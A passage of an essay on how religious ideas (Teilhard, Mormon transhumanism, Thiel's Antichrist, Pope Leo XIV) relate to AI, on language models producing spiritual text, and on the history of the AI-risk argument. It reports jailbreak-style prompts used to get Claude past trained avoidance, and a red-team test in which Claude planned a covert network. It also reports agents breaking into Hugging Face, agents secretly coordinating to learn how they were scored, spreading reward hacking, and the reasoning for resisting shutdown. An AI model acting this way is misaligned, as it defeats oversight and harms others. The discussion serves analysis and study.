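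Governments also joined the race. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, largely for military reasons. Vinge had predicted this sort of pressure in 1993. It keeps people in the race who might otherwise prefer to stop, but it began too late to explain why anyone founded DeepMind or OpenAI.

Chinese laboratories are a useful test of the thesis because most of their founders built their careers outside the Californian and Oxford circles that Gebru and Torres describe. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023 and also aims to build AGI, told an interviewer that year that the work made little commercial sense and that curiosity was the reason for doing it. He may have picked up the goal from OpenAI, and so been influenced indirectly by the Californian movements, but he didn't need their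 picture of the future to find the problem interesting.

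## Where do the religious versions survive, and what do they say about AI?

Teilhard still has followers in the Catholic Church, some Mormons expect technology to raise the dead, and the investor Peter Thiel gives lectures on the Antichrist. All of them state their religious premises openly, but some want to restrain AI while others think restraint is the real danger. Even people who share a tradition disagree, so the source of someone's ideas is a poor guide to what they want done about AI. Chatbots also produce text with the same religious vocabulary, whether or not anyone believes it.

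### Leo XIV on human limits

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican bulletin *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). *Rerum Novarum* defended the rights of industrial workers, so the date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as an upheaval comparable to industrialization.

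Leo is alarmed that machines will displace workers, and he argues that AI is not a neutral instrument because technology carries a view of what people are. He also notices that people turn to AI for advice, company and even love, and fears that they may lose the desire for one another. In paragraph 239 he asks readers to cherish occasions "where physical presence remains crucial", such as shared meals and time with the lonely, and writes that "every person's body is a dwelling place of God".

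The letter discusses transhumanism by name. According to *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, an otherwise critical essay from the Center for Christogenesis, Leo rejects the vision of a human-machine hybrid crossing into "a new evolutionary stage". He thinks people learn to love, and open themselves to God, through their weakness and mortality, so someone who removed those limits would lose something essential.

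This argument is stronger against immortality than against medicine. Polio was also a human limit, and the Church runs thousands of hospitals to treat illness. Anyone who defends human limits needs a way to distinguish those that make love possible from those that only cause suffering. But Leo's main worries, about work and companionship, don't depend on whether machines ever surpass people.

### Delio's reply

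Ilia Delio, a Franciscan theologian at Villanova University, replied on 8 June 2026 with a column, *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed*. She thinks Leo asked the right question, about what it means to be human in the age of AI, but that his answer, "remain", is "too small for the moment it addresses". She states her premise in Villanova's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical*: "Technology is integral to evolution."

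Delio sets out her argument more fully in her longer essay for the Center for Christogenesis. Leo teaches that relations with others make people who they are, as in the Trinity. Delio thinks this commits him to more than he accepts. If relations make a person, she argues, then a vast new web of relations through machines could be the next medium of personhood rather than end it. She proposes replacing "remain" with "become", adding that humans exist only because an earlier form of life surpassed itself, so crossing another threshold would be what evolution has always done.

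Neither step is secure. Delio agrees with Leo that no machine can counterfeit real community, so she needs a way to tell the new relations that help people from those that only imitate help. Evolution also often replaces the older form. Even if humans came from something that surpassed itself, whatever comes after them might not be good and might not include them.

Delio doesn't want machines to replace people. She uses "transhumanism" to mean using technology to perfect or escape the individual body, and prefers what she calls Teilhard's ultrahumanism, in which technology draws people together into a richer shared consciousness. She describes the Omega Point as the convergence of all consciousness on a centre of love, which she identifies with Christ, and denies that it is a technological singularity. Teilhard also wrote, less reassuringly, of the "evacuation" of the old mankind, which Delio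 leaves out.

Her deepest disagreement with Leo is about God. She argues that God always acts on people from outside in the encyclical. She thinks a church that teaches this leaves its members with nothing divine inside themselves, so they look for the divine elsewhere and find it in the machine. She takes this idea from the psychologist Carl Jung, who called the process projection. Her guess is interesting, but she offers no evidence for it, and people may talk to chatbots simply because chatbots are available at any hour.

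Leo and Delio both fear that technology will crush the individual, as Teilhard sometimes did. Leo calls for governance and protection. Delio calls for a deeper inner life, which may be good advice but isn't something a parliament can legislate.

Other Catholics disagree about how far apart the two positions are. The Association of Catholic Priests' *Does ‘Humanness’ Evolve?* says Delio's essay startlingly mixes "faint praise with radical criticism" of the encyclical, which Christian commentators had generally welcomed. An admirer of Delio's commented under her essay that parts of the encyclical almost anticipate Teilhard, such as a line about cooperating "in the work of creation". He also quoted Pope Francis, who in March 2025 had called Teilhard's attempt to talk with the sciences "partial and unfinished, but daring and inspiring".

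### Resurrection with a body

Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, taught that God found himself among lesser intelligences and set about helping them become like him. Mormons who take this literally can see technology as part of the process. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, compares these ideas with modern cosmism in *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (2010, updated January 2026), where he goes through the Ten Cosmist Convictions that Prisco and Goertzel had drawn up.

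He agrees with most of them, especially the prediction that science will fulfil religious prophecies, "PARTICULARLY resurrection of the dead". As a Mormon, he reaches Fedorov's conclusion from Smith's teaching.

He is less sure about copying minds into computers. Mormons regard having a body as a step towards godhood, whereas many religions treat the body as something to escape. Mormons also hold that heaven is incomplete until the dead have bodies again. Leo also gives the body religious importance, but he concludes that people should accept its limits, while Cannon hopes technology will overcome death and resurrect the dead.

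Cannon also supposes that other civilisations have already followed this path and become gods, and that evolution on Earth is part of something they intended. He says he believes this for "practical and moral reasons". Such reasons might justify a hope, but they aren't evidence of what has happened elsewhere. Tsiolkovsky's belief in happy planets has the same problem.

Cannon is more cautious about risk than the convictions are. In the Bible, Jonah prophesies that Nineveh will be destroyed, but the city survives because its people change their behaviour. Cannon concludes that people should treat prophecies of disaster as warnings and act on them. He mentions *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, and worries about believers who think such catastrophes have to happen. The convictions promise abundance, but he expects new kinds of scarcity and says complacency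 will never be justified.

It is hard to know which of these statements he would defend as predictions, because he says he intends his writing about Mormon mythology as something closer to ritual, "neither fiction nor fact merely".

### Thiel's Antichrist

Cannon uses end-times prophecy to urge care, while Thiel uses it against people he thinks are too careful. In the autumn of 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. Dawn, drawing on recordings that The Washington Post reviewed, reports that he argued that people who propose limits on technology threaten to destroy the United States and bring about global totalitarian rule. He called the climate activist Greta Thunberg and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

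In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who will rule shortly before Christ returns. Fortune (2026) quotes Thiel describing the modern Antichrist as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples included Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once helped to fund.

Thiel and Sam Wolfe developed the theory in an essay for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*. The essay's Antichrist is a kindly administrator who promises peace and safety, and people give him power because they fear climate change, nuclear war and AI. In this account, campaigners for worldwide treaties or a halt to AI unintentionally help to build the institutions he would need.

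This is apocalyptic in the strict sense because it claims to reveal a hidden plan behind current events. Steiner made a similar claim a century earlier, but he associated his evil power, Ahriman, with mechanisation, whereas Thiel sees the danger in people who want to slow technological development.

The essay relies heavily on a story about the Antichrist that the philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. The villain is a humanitarian and pacifist who wins the world's gratitude before he rules it. Solovyov's friend Fedorov wanted all humanity to unite in a single task, and the story is a famous warning about who might lead that effort.

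Thiel's political worry is reasonable. A body that could inspect every large data centre on Earth would be very powerful, and somebody might abuse that power. But most governments have signed treaties on nuclear weapons and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and no world ruler has followed. The theology makes the worry harder to examine because, under Thiel's theory, a sensible and well-meaning regulator is exactly the kind of person to fear. Lichtenberg observes that this description fits nearly everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments. He grants that Thiel may be sincere, but says the theory prevents debate, since nobody can discuss the design of a rule in good faith with someone they believe serves the Antichrist.

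Solovyov's story doesn't single out regulators either, and critics of technology companies could use it just as easily. His Antichrist wins over most Christians by offering each church what it has always wanted, and an old monk exposes him by asking what he believes about Christ. The Antichrist's chief assistant is a magician who has mastered the latest Western science and can direct atmospheric electricity.

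Lichtenberg says that Thiel has reportedly extended the argument to Leo, whose openness to regulating AI would make the Pope an unwitting helper too.

### Claude on the Omega Point

Large language models now produce text about the noosphere, as people do. These programs generate text one word at a time by calculating how likely each possible word is to come next and picking one. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) examined what such a program produces when a person steers it towards religion.

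Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, held two long conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The first, mostly about consciousness, ran to 43,000 words over 49 turns. The second, about the end of the world and related themes, ran to 14,000 words over 38 turns. Anthropic had trained the model to avoid some of these subjects, so Shanahan used tricks to get it to discuss them. He opened the first conversation by typing that he was whispering and that nobody would see the answer. In the second, he had Claude act as the command line of an all-powerful computer and ran an imaginary program on it called "create_mindfire". He then called up Maitreya, the future Buddha.

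Beth Singler, of the University of Zurich, had done fieldwork among New Age believers and transhumanists. She and Shanahan treated the transcripts much as she would an interview. They traced where the words and images came from, setting aside whether the statements were true.

The replies mixed the goddess Kali, the Tao, Gnosticism and the World Teacher of the Theosophists. They repeatedly included "noosphere", "Omega Point", "global brain" and other terms common in writing on the singularity. They included no specifically Islamic terms, although Islam has about two billion followers. This absence suggests the replies reflected a particular kind of spiritual and technical writing rather than the beliefs of humanity as a whole.

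Shanahan and Singler suggest that Claude produced Teilhard's terms because they occur together with transhumanist and religious ones, not because it understood how they came to be connected. Histories of transhumanism mention Teilhard, *Wired* linked him to the internet, and many web pages repeat both connections. Training adjusts a model to predict text like this, so "Omega Point" becomes a likely phrase in a conversation about AI and the fate of the cosmos. Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't identify the documents, but Teilhard's vocabulary almost certainly reached Claude through text. No one has shown that it reached Kurzweil that way.

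Shanahan's prompts influenced Claude's replies a great deal. He introduced Maitreya and "mindfire" himself and kept urging the model to go further. Claude's replies included whispering only when his messages did. Because he steered both conversations this way, they can't show what a model does without such encouragement.

### Two copies of one model

Anthropic's report released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 describes an experiment with much less steering. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other lavishly, and by 30 turns most were discussing cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often using Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space to represent silence.

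In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per transcript and "universe" about 38 times. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. The themes were often Buddhist, but the copies of the model almost never referred to supernatural beings. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who ran the experiments recalls "one surreal night" of reading transcripts that nearly all developed in the same way.

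Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points. The company said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of safety tests in which the model had a specific task or role. In one test, where an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, Claude began by planning a secret network with cryptocurrency and dead drops and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

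Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers a simpler explanation for these conversations than Theosophy does, though a Theosophist might take them as confirmation. Each copy of Claude builds on what the other has written, so a bias too small to notice in a single reply can grow. Alexander compares this to an image generator that keeps working from its own pictures until a slight bias becomes a caricature.

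Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose one sentence in a hundred is spiritual at first, and each turn multiplies that share by 1.1. The share would be about 2% after seven turns and 17% after thirty. This fits another of Anthropic's findings, that when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual material appeared.

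Alexander's explanation accounts for the growth but not for the initial bias it depends on. Training a model to be warm, curious and open-minded about its own nature could plausibly create that bias.

### Other models

If the conversations were contact with a cosmic mind, one would expect different models to end up saying roughly the same things. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The conversations began alike but diverged as each model settled into its own pattern. When different models debated each other, some shifted their partners towards their own style. Claude Haiku had a strong effect on its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The debates covered social and political questions, so they test the general mechanism but not the spiritual talk itself.

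Later Claude models also behave differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of 200 conversations per model. Consciousness is the main topic in about 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, while the most common topic for Claude Opus 4.6 is performativity, at about 46 per cent. A companion page, *Section 7*, reports that half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, and that 55 per cent ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself instead of bliss. These differences presumably come from changes Anthropic made to its models, rather than from any change in the universe.

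In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) provide the most direct evidence. They gave eight models from six laboratories a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's basic beliefs about the world. One of its scales measures whether people see the world as alive and having intentions, or as mechanical and indifferent. The models scored below the human average on all four scales, and furthest below it on this one, so although they can produce pages about cosmic unity, their answers tend to deny that the world is alive when they are asked directly.

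Their answers also changed easily. A 171-word prompt based on Buddhist ideas raised the "alive" score, and an instruction to act as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes raised it slightly. A version of Meta's Llama with only its initial training on text scored within the human range on this scale, and Meta's further training lowered the score. Several models, but not all, reached the bliss state when they talked to themselves. Those conversations led to the most aligned answers in the safety tests, which may be useful to engineers but has no bearing on whether the universe is a mind.

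*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes prompting GPT, Claude and Gemini models to keep attending to their own processing. All three families then produced reports of experience in notably similar terms. The similarity might reflect something about how such systems work, but the companies also train them on much of the same writing. Whether a model can be conscious is a serious question, but a conscious model would still be just one more mind in the universe, and its agreement with Teilhard would be no better evidence than a person's.

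The likelihood ratio used to test for borrowed ideas also applies here. Religious texts, later training and feedback between copies would produce the cosmic talk whether or not a cosmic mind existed, so the ratio is close to one and the talk is little evidence either way.

More of this text may be coming. Shanahan and Singler describe online communities interested in "hyperstition", the idea that a story can help make itself come true. Some members hope to put the right kind of conversation into the training data of future models, and so bring about the kind of powerful AI they want.

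## Do the arguments for AI risk depend on these traditions?

The main argument that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity does not depend on Theosophy, cosmism or Teilhard. The people who developed it drew on Darwin, board games, nuclear physics, economics and a few fairy tales, and none of its steps requires history to have a purpose. Some claims that often accompany it, such as that superintelligence is humanity's destiny or that it will end all serious disagreement, resemble older teachings, but a person can reject those claims and still accept nearly all of the warning.

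### The warning from Butler to Bostrom

In an 1863 letter reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed humanity as ruler of the Earth, a question he had often heard people debate. He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, with the lever as its simplest organism. The watch, he wrote, had evolved from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He argued that people were creating their own successors, because by keeping the designs that served them best, they did for machines what natural selection does for animals.

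Butler expected the machines to treat people well because they needed people to fuel them, repair them and, above all, build new ones. They would look after people much as farmers look after livestock. He conceded that this might change, since some machines were already helping to make others. His reassurance would no longer hold once machines could run the mines, factories and power stations by themselves. He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. It is hard to tell how serious he was, but Turing and Wiener both treated his idea as a real forecast.

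In a talk from about 1951, Turing reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, referring his audience to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had expanded his letter. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from 1951, in which Turing suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought people would still feel greatly humbled. He did not explain why a machine would want control.

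In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) explained how a machine could do great harm without wanting control. He described a program that played draughts. It gave numerical weights to factors such as captured pieces and freedom of movement, then adjusted the weights according to what had worked in earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener imagined a similar machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Engineers could not train it on real wars, so they would have to use a war game. If the scoring rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

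In the same way, a factory machine set to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody wanted. Wiener concluded that people must make sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". They can't rely on correcting the purpose later, because a fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. He also saw a conflict in wanting a machine to be both clever and obedient. He thought the Romans had the same problem when they bought clever Greek slaves who ended up managing their masters.

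Good added self-improvement to the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

By definition, the machine would be a better designer than any person, but it doesn't follow that the improvements would go on for long. If every generation is 10 per cent better than the last, ability grows without limit. If the gains halve each time, to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, ability levels off at about 21 per cent above the first machine's. Good made a rough argument from cost that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. But he did not show that such gains would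 continue.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who quote Good often leave out this proviso. He traces Good's interest partly to neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain. IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate an early one, the Perceptron, and two years later Good gave the first talks on which he based his paper. He then believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

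The phrase "intelligence explosion" had closer models in nuclear physics than in the apocalyptic ideas it may call to mind. In 1950 Turing compared most minds to an atomic pile below the critical size, in which the disturbance from an incoming neutron soon dies away, and asked whether a machine could be "super-critical". Von Neumann, who had helped to design the atomic bomb, described a similar threshold in 1949, in a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk. He thought that above a critical size, automata could build others more complex than themselves, so that the process could become "explosive".

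The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed Wiener's point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win if someone switches it off. Unless its designers prevent it, the robot therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, and another to acquire more computing power. Omohundro relied on the theory of rational choice that von Neumann had worked out with the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

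In 2012 Bostrom named the two ideas that most later versions of the argument for AI risk use. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence means that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

Yudkowsky came to fear superintelligence and warn about it after rejecting the belief that most resembled the older teachings. In the late 1990s he wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, partly because he thought that if anything was truly right, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover it and act on it. Tsiolkovsky had assumed nearly the same thing about his higher beings. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was a serious mistake, and that a mind could be extremely intelligent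 yet care about nothing that people value.

### Traces of religion

This secular line is well documented by the four grades of evidence. Turing and Wiener cited Butler. Good discussed intelligent machines with Turing while they were breaking German codes. Vinge and Bostrom both quoted Good. Neither Butler's letter nor Wiener's article cites a Theosophist, a cosmist or Teilhard. Bostrom discussed Teilhard in his history of transhumanism, but mainly to separate him from Good and Vinge. Religion does appear in this secular line, though, sometimes in surprising places.

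Butler called the machines "glorious creatures" and promised that "Sin, shame, and sorrow will have no place among them", which makes them sound like angels. Sixteen years later, in a series of articles called *God the Known and God the Unknown*, he argued that all living things together make up one vast person, who is God. This is a version of cosmic mind, and it resembles the beliefs of the Theosophists and cosmists. But Butler forecast the supremacy of machines in the earlier letter, which makes no use of this belief.

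In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Turing wrote that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. He took this from psychical research, a field that grew up around Victorian spiritualism. But he raised telepathy as an objection to the idea that machines can think, since a telepathic human might do something in his test that a computer couldn't, and he proposed a "telepathy-proof room" in response. To the objection that only God can give a soul, he suggested that God could give one to a machine, though he added that he was "not very impressed with theological arguments" for anything.

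The largest exception is Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc*, a book on cybernetics and religion. Wiener called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem, a man of clay whom a rabbi in Prague is supposed to have brought to life with sacred words. The legend has roots in Jewish mysticism, so an esoteric tradition does appear in the work of someone who shaped the argument about AI. Wiener also discussed the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which God plays a kind of game against the Devil, whom he made. That would hardly be a game, since an all-powerful creator can't lose to his own creature, but the man who wrote the draughts program did lose to it.

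Wiener said he wanted to use machines to cast some light on religion, so he mostly reasoned from engineering to theology. His 1960 article had also retold stories of magic, including "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a talisman to wish for £200 and receives it as compensation when his son dies in a factory. The story memorably illustrates how an instruction can go wrong, but the bottle factory example makes the same point without magic.

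According to Barrat, Good lost his belief in God when his sister died in a theatre fire. He liked to say that God provided more coincidences to people who doubted her existence. In a passage of his 1965 paper, reprinted on the web page *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good suggested that meaning and understanding might have evolved because they save effort. He added that "metaphysically" one might say that "the function of evolution is the attainment of understanding". The remark resembles Teilhard's ideas, but Good put an exclamation mark after it, and it plays no part in his argument for the intelligence explosion.

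### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The title is their conclusion about any superintelligence that people build with methods like the present ones. A more cautious form of the argument has four premises:

1. Machines can exceed human ability at almost every intellectual task.
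2. Such machines may pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Most goals give a capable machine reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
4. People may fail to stop it.

Together these premises imply that a disaster is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it is nearly certain. To show that, the second and fourth premises would have to say "almost certainly will" instead of "may", which would take much more evidence. Even the stronger version is a prediction about what certain machines would do, so someone who thinks history has no particular direction could accept it.

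**Machines can exceed human ability.** This premise now has strong support. By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, though they were less reliable at open-ended work where nobody can quickly check the answer. The premise assumes that a physical system can think and that the human brain is not the best possible system for thinking. The second assumption is probably true, because the brain runs on only about 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal.

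Much of evolutionary spiritualism contradicts this premise, since Wallace and Blavatsky both denied that physical evolution could produce the human mind unaided. If they were right, engineers working only with matter would presumably fail too. The premise also doesn't require evolution to aim at intelligence. Computers have surpassed people at multiplication, and nobody attributes that to a cosmic purpose.

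A modern AI system may end up with goals its developers didn't intend. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system does well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different aims could produce the same good training results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply almost no energy.

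The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 supports the premise. In July, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. They seemed to be doing so mainly to learn how the evaluators were scoring the test. In November, Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* found that agents which rarely cheated alone nearly always did so after seeing a teammate get away with it. These incidents show that developers can't yet reliably get the behaviour they want, though not that a more capable system would have lasting goals of its own.

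Tsiolkovsky expected higher beings to be kind, at least to atoms, and Teilhard expected love to unite all minds eventually. A superintelligence would be much safer if either was right. The case for AI risk also doesn't depend on an evil power such as Steiner's Ahriman. Eden (2016) concludes in *The Singularity Controversy* that nearly all careful accounts of the risk describe indifferent machines and reject the idea of malevolent ones. The Singularity Institute likewise dismissed stories about machines with "primate-like resentment for their low tribal status". It worried that a machine might divert scarce resources that people need.

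**Most goals give a machine reason to gather resources and resist being switched off.** Suppose a machine has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 20 per cent chance if people switch it off, and that resisting carries a 30 per cent risk of making the goal impossible. If it resists, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 per cent, far better than 20 per cent. The calculation is the same whether the goal is proving theorems or making bottles.

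The calculation assumes that the machine plans ahead and pursues only its goal. A machine whose goal is to finish today's invoices and then stop has little reason to seize a power station. Developers also train AI systems to accept correction, and they don't pick goals at random from all possible goals, so a claim about "most goals" is weaker evidence about real systems than it seems. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the premise in one respect, since the agents appear to have sought access to other people's computers as a means to something else.

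This premise is about the purposes of particular machines. Like people, machines could have purposes even if the universe has none.

**People may fail to stop it.** Wiener's point about speed supports this premise, and so does the ease of copying software to many computers. But an AI system still needs chips, electricity and people to maintain both, and Butler offered roughly this reassurance. Other AI systems might also help defend people. Nobody has tested any of this against a superintelligence, so this premise is the hardest of the four to assess.

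It also has the most interesting religious precedent. Moynihan points to late medieval debates about omnipotence, in which Islamic and Christian theologians, including William of Ockham, objected that a fully rational universe would limit God's freedom. They distinguished what God actually does, which respects morality and natural law, from the far wider range of what he could do. Moynihan compares this to the difference between an aligned superintelligence, whose goals fit human interests, and an unaligned one.

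The comparison is a fair criticism of writers who let a superintelligence do whatever they can imagine. But the premise requires only enough power to overcome human defences, just as a chess program can beat the world champion without being omnipotent. Wiener had warned against such superlatives. He thought that "omnipotence", even when applied to God, was a loose term for very great power.

One version of the warning doesn't depend on unintended goals. Pueyo supposes that engineers have solved that problem, so that superintelligent systems do exactly what the market rewards. Firms grow faster when they retain more of their output after wages, payments to investors, depreciation and taxes, so competition favours those that pay workers and owners as little as possible. In the extreme case both payments fall to zero, and the economy keeps growing without benefiting anybody. Like natural selection,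 this process has a direction but no purpose. Pueyo assumes that governments don't interfere, which makes this more a thought experiment than a forecast.

### Inevitability and destiny

People who accept the four premises often add that superintelligence is bound to come. Teilhard thought the union of humanity was irresistible, and Blavatsky had a timetable of Rounds and races. Secular writers usually cite competition, as Vinge did and Good later did in 1998. Competition is a real pressure, but rivals sometimes agree to limit it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

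The warning about superintelligence doesn't depend on the claim that it is inevitable, and the case for acting on the warning is stronger without that claim. The Singularity Institute wrote, "If the outcome were predetermined there would be no point in trying to intervene." Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide halt, which suggests they think superintelligence can be prevented. Butler ran into this difficulty in 1863, when he wrote that no truly philosophical person could doubt that machines would one day rule the world, then asked everyone in the next paragraph to smash them.

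Calling a predicted outcome destiny also implies approval of it, as it did for Huxley, Teilhard and Kurzweil. Moynihan now thinks he may have gone too far in a similar way at the end of his 2020 book on the history of the idea of human extinction, where he considered whether intellect might have a cosmic duty to triumph over nature.

The idea of destiny is very hard to combine with the warning about AI, because if machines are meant to replace people, then replacing them is a success. Eden separates two kinds of singularity that the press often confuses: one in which machines overtake humanity, which people mostly fear, and one in which human beings merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing, which people mostly hope for. The older teachings are much closer to the merger. Showing that talk of destiny is religious therefore raises questions about some arguments for building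 superintelligence, but hardly any about the argument for fearing it.

### All the minds that might ever live

In 2003 Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people the reachable universe could support. He took the supercluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way to contain about 10¹³ stars. If engineers built computers around each star that could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind takes about 10¹⁷, then the number of minds that could run at once is

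10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

For readers who doubt that a computer could run a mind, he also gave a total of 10²³ biological people, assuming ten billion around each star.

Every year of delay in settling the stars would therefore mean that an enormous number of possible people never live. Bostrom nonetheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 per cent of it, while extinction wastes it all. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a delay of 10 million years. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many later writers use Bostrom's phrase to mean the loss from extinction, and suggests "astronomical stakes" for that meaning.

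Moynihan traces the goal of filling the universe with life to religion. Theists used to assume that God had made the universe as full of life as possible because such a universe was best. Flammarion, du Prel and Tsiolkovsky also believed in a heavily populated universe. Moynihan argues that because astronomers have found no sign of other minds, people now treat a universe full of life as a goal instead of a fact. He adds that judging the whole history of the cosmos good or bad takes a neutral viewpoint much like that of an all-knowing God.

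The likeness is real, but Bostrom's conclusion rests on an ethical argument. Utilitarians hold that people should produce as much well-being as they can, whoever enjoys it. His calculation also counts people who might never exist. One reason to count them is that it would be wrong to bury a bomb that would hurt somebody in 200 years, even though the victim isn't alive yet. But a person who never exists doesn't miss anything, and many philosophers think nobody is obliged to create happy people. Bostrom argued that utilitarians who care only about existing people should still accept a modified version of his conclusion, because those people might live for an extremely long time if they survive until technology is advanced enough.

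The warning about AI doesn't depend on counting these future people. About 8 billion people are alive now. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the number who died in the Second World War. Anyone who thinks the chance is that high has a strong reason to reduce it.

Without the astronomical numbers, a tiny reduction in the risk no longer outweighs almost everything else people could do. Losing that conclusion may be good, because nearly any harm to living people can look negligible when weighed against 10³⁸ minds. Tsiolkovsky had already treated present suffering as negligible because of his faith in a happy cosmos, but the objection doesn't depend on his example.

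### A settled history and a cosmic host

Some people hope that an aligned superintelligence would settle the great questions of how to live. Moynihan compares this hope to the Christian expectation of a happy millennium after ordinary history has ended. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then act where their wishes agreed. His proposal depends on people largely agreeing once they have thought long enough, and Teilhard similarly hoped for a unanimous humanity. The proposal doesn't refer to the millennium.

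Moynihan doubts that history can have a correct final state. He quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's remark that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together", so people must always choose between them and lose something. A society can't have both complete liberty and complete equality, for example, and more intelligence won't change that. He also thinks people discover what they value by living, arguing and changing their minds. An AI that had permanently enforced the best opinion of 1750 would have preserved much of the slavery of that time. Yudkowsky designed his proposal partly to avoid this, because the AI would allow for how people's opinions would develop, though it would still have to predict those opinions correctly.

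The warning doesn't depend on this hope. If anything, doubts about a final answer are another reason to worry, since even an obedient superintelligence could make somebody's mistaken values permanent.

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) is closer to the older teachings than anything else in the secular line of thought. The cosmic host is whatever being or group of beings has the most influence over the cosmos. It might consist of advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation that people live in, other superintelligences, or a God or gods. Bostrom argues that such a host may well exist and have its own norms. If so, people might have moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms as well as serving human beings. He recommends humility because humanity would be a very junior member of this cosmic society.

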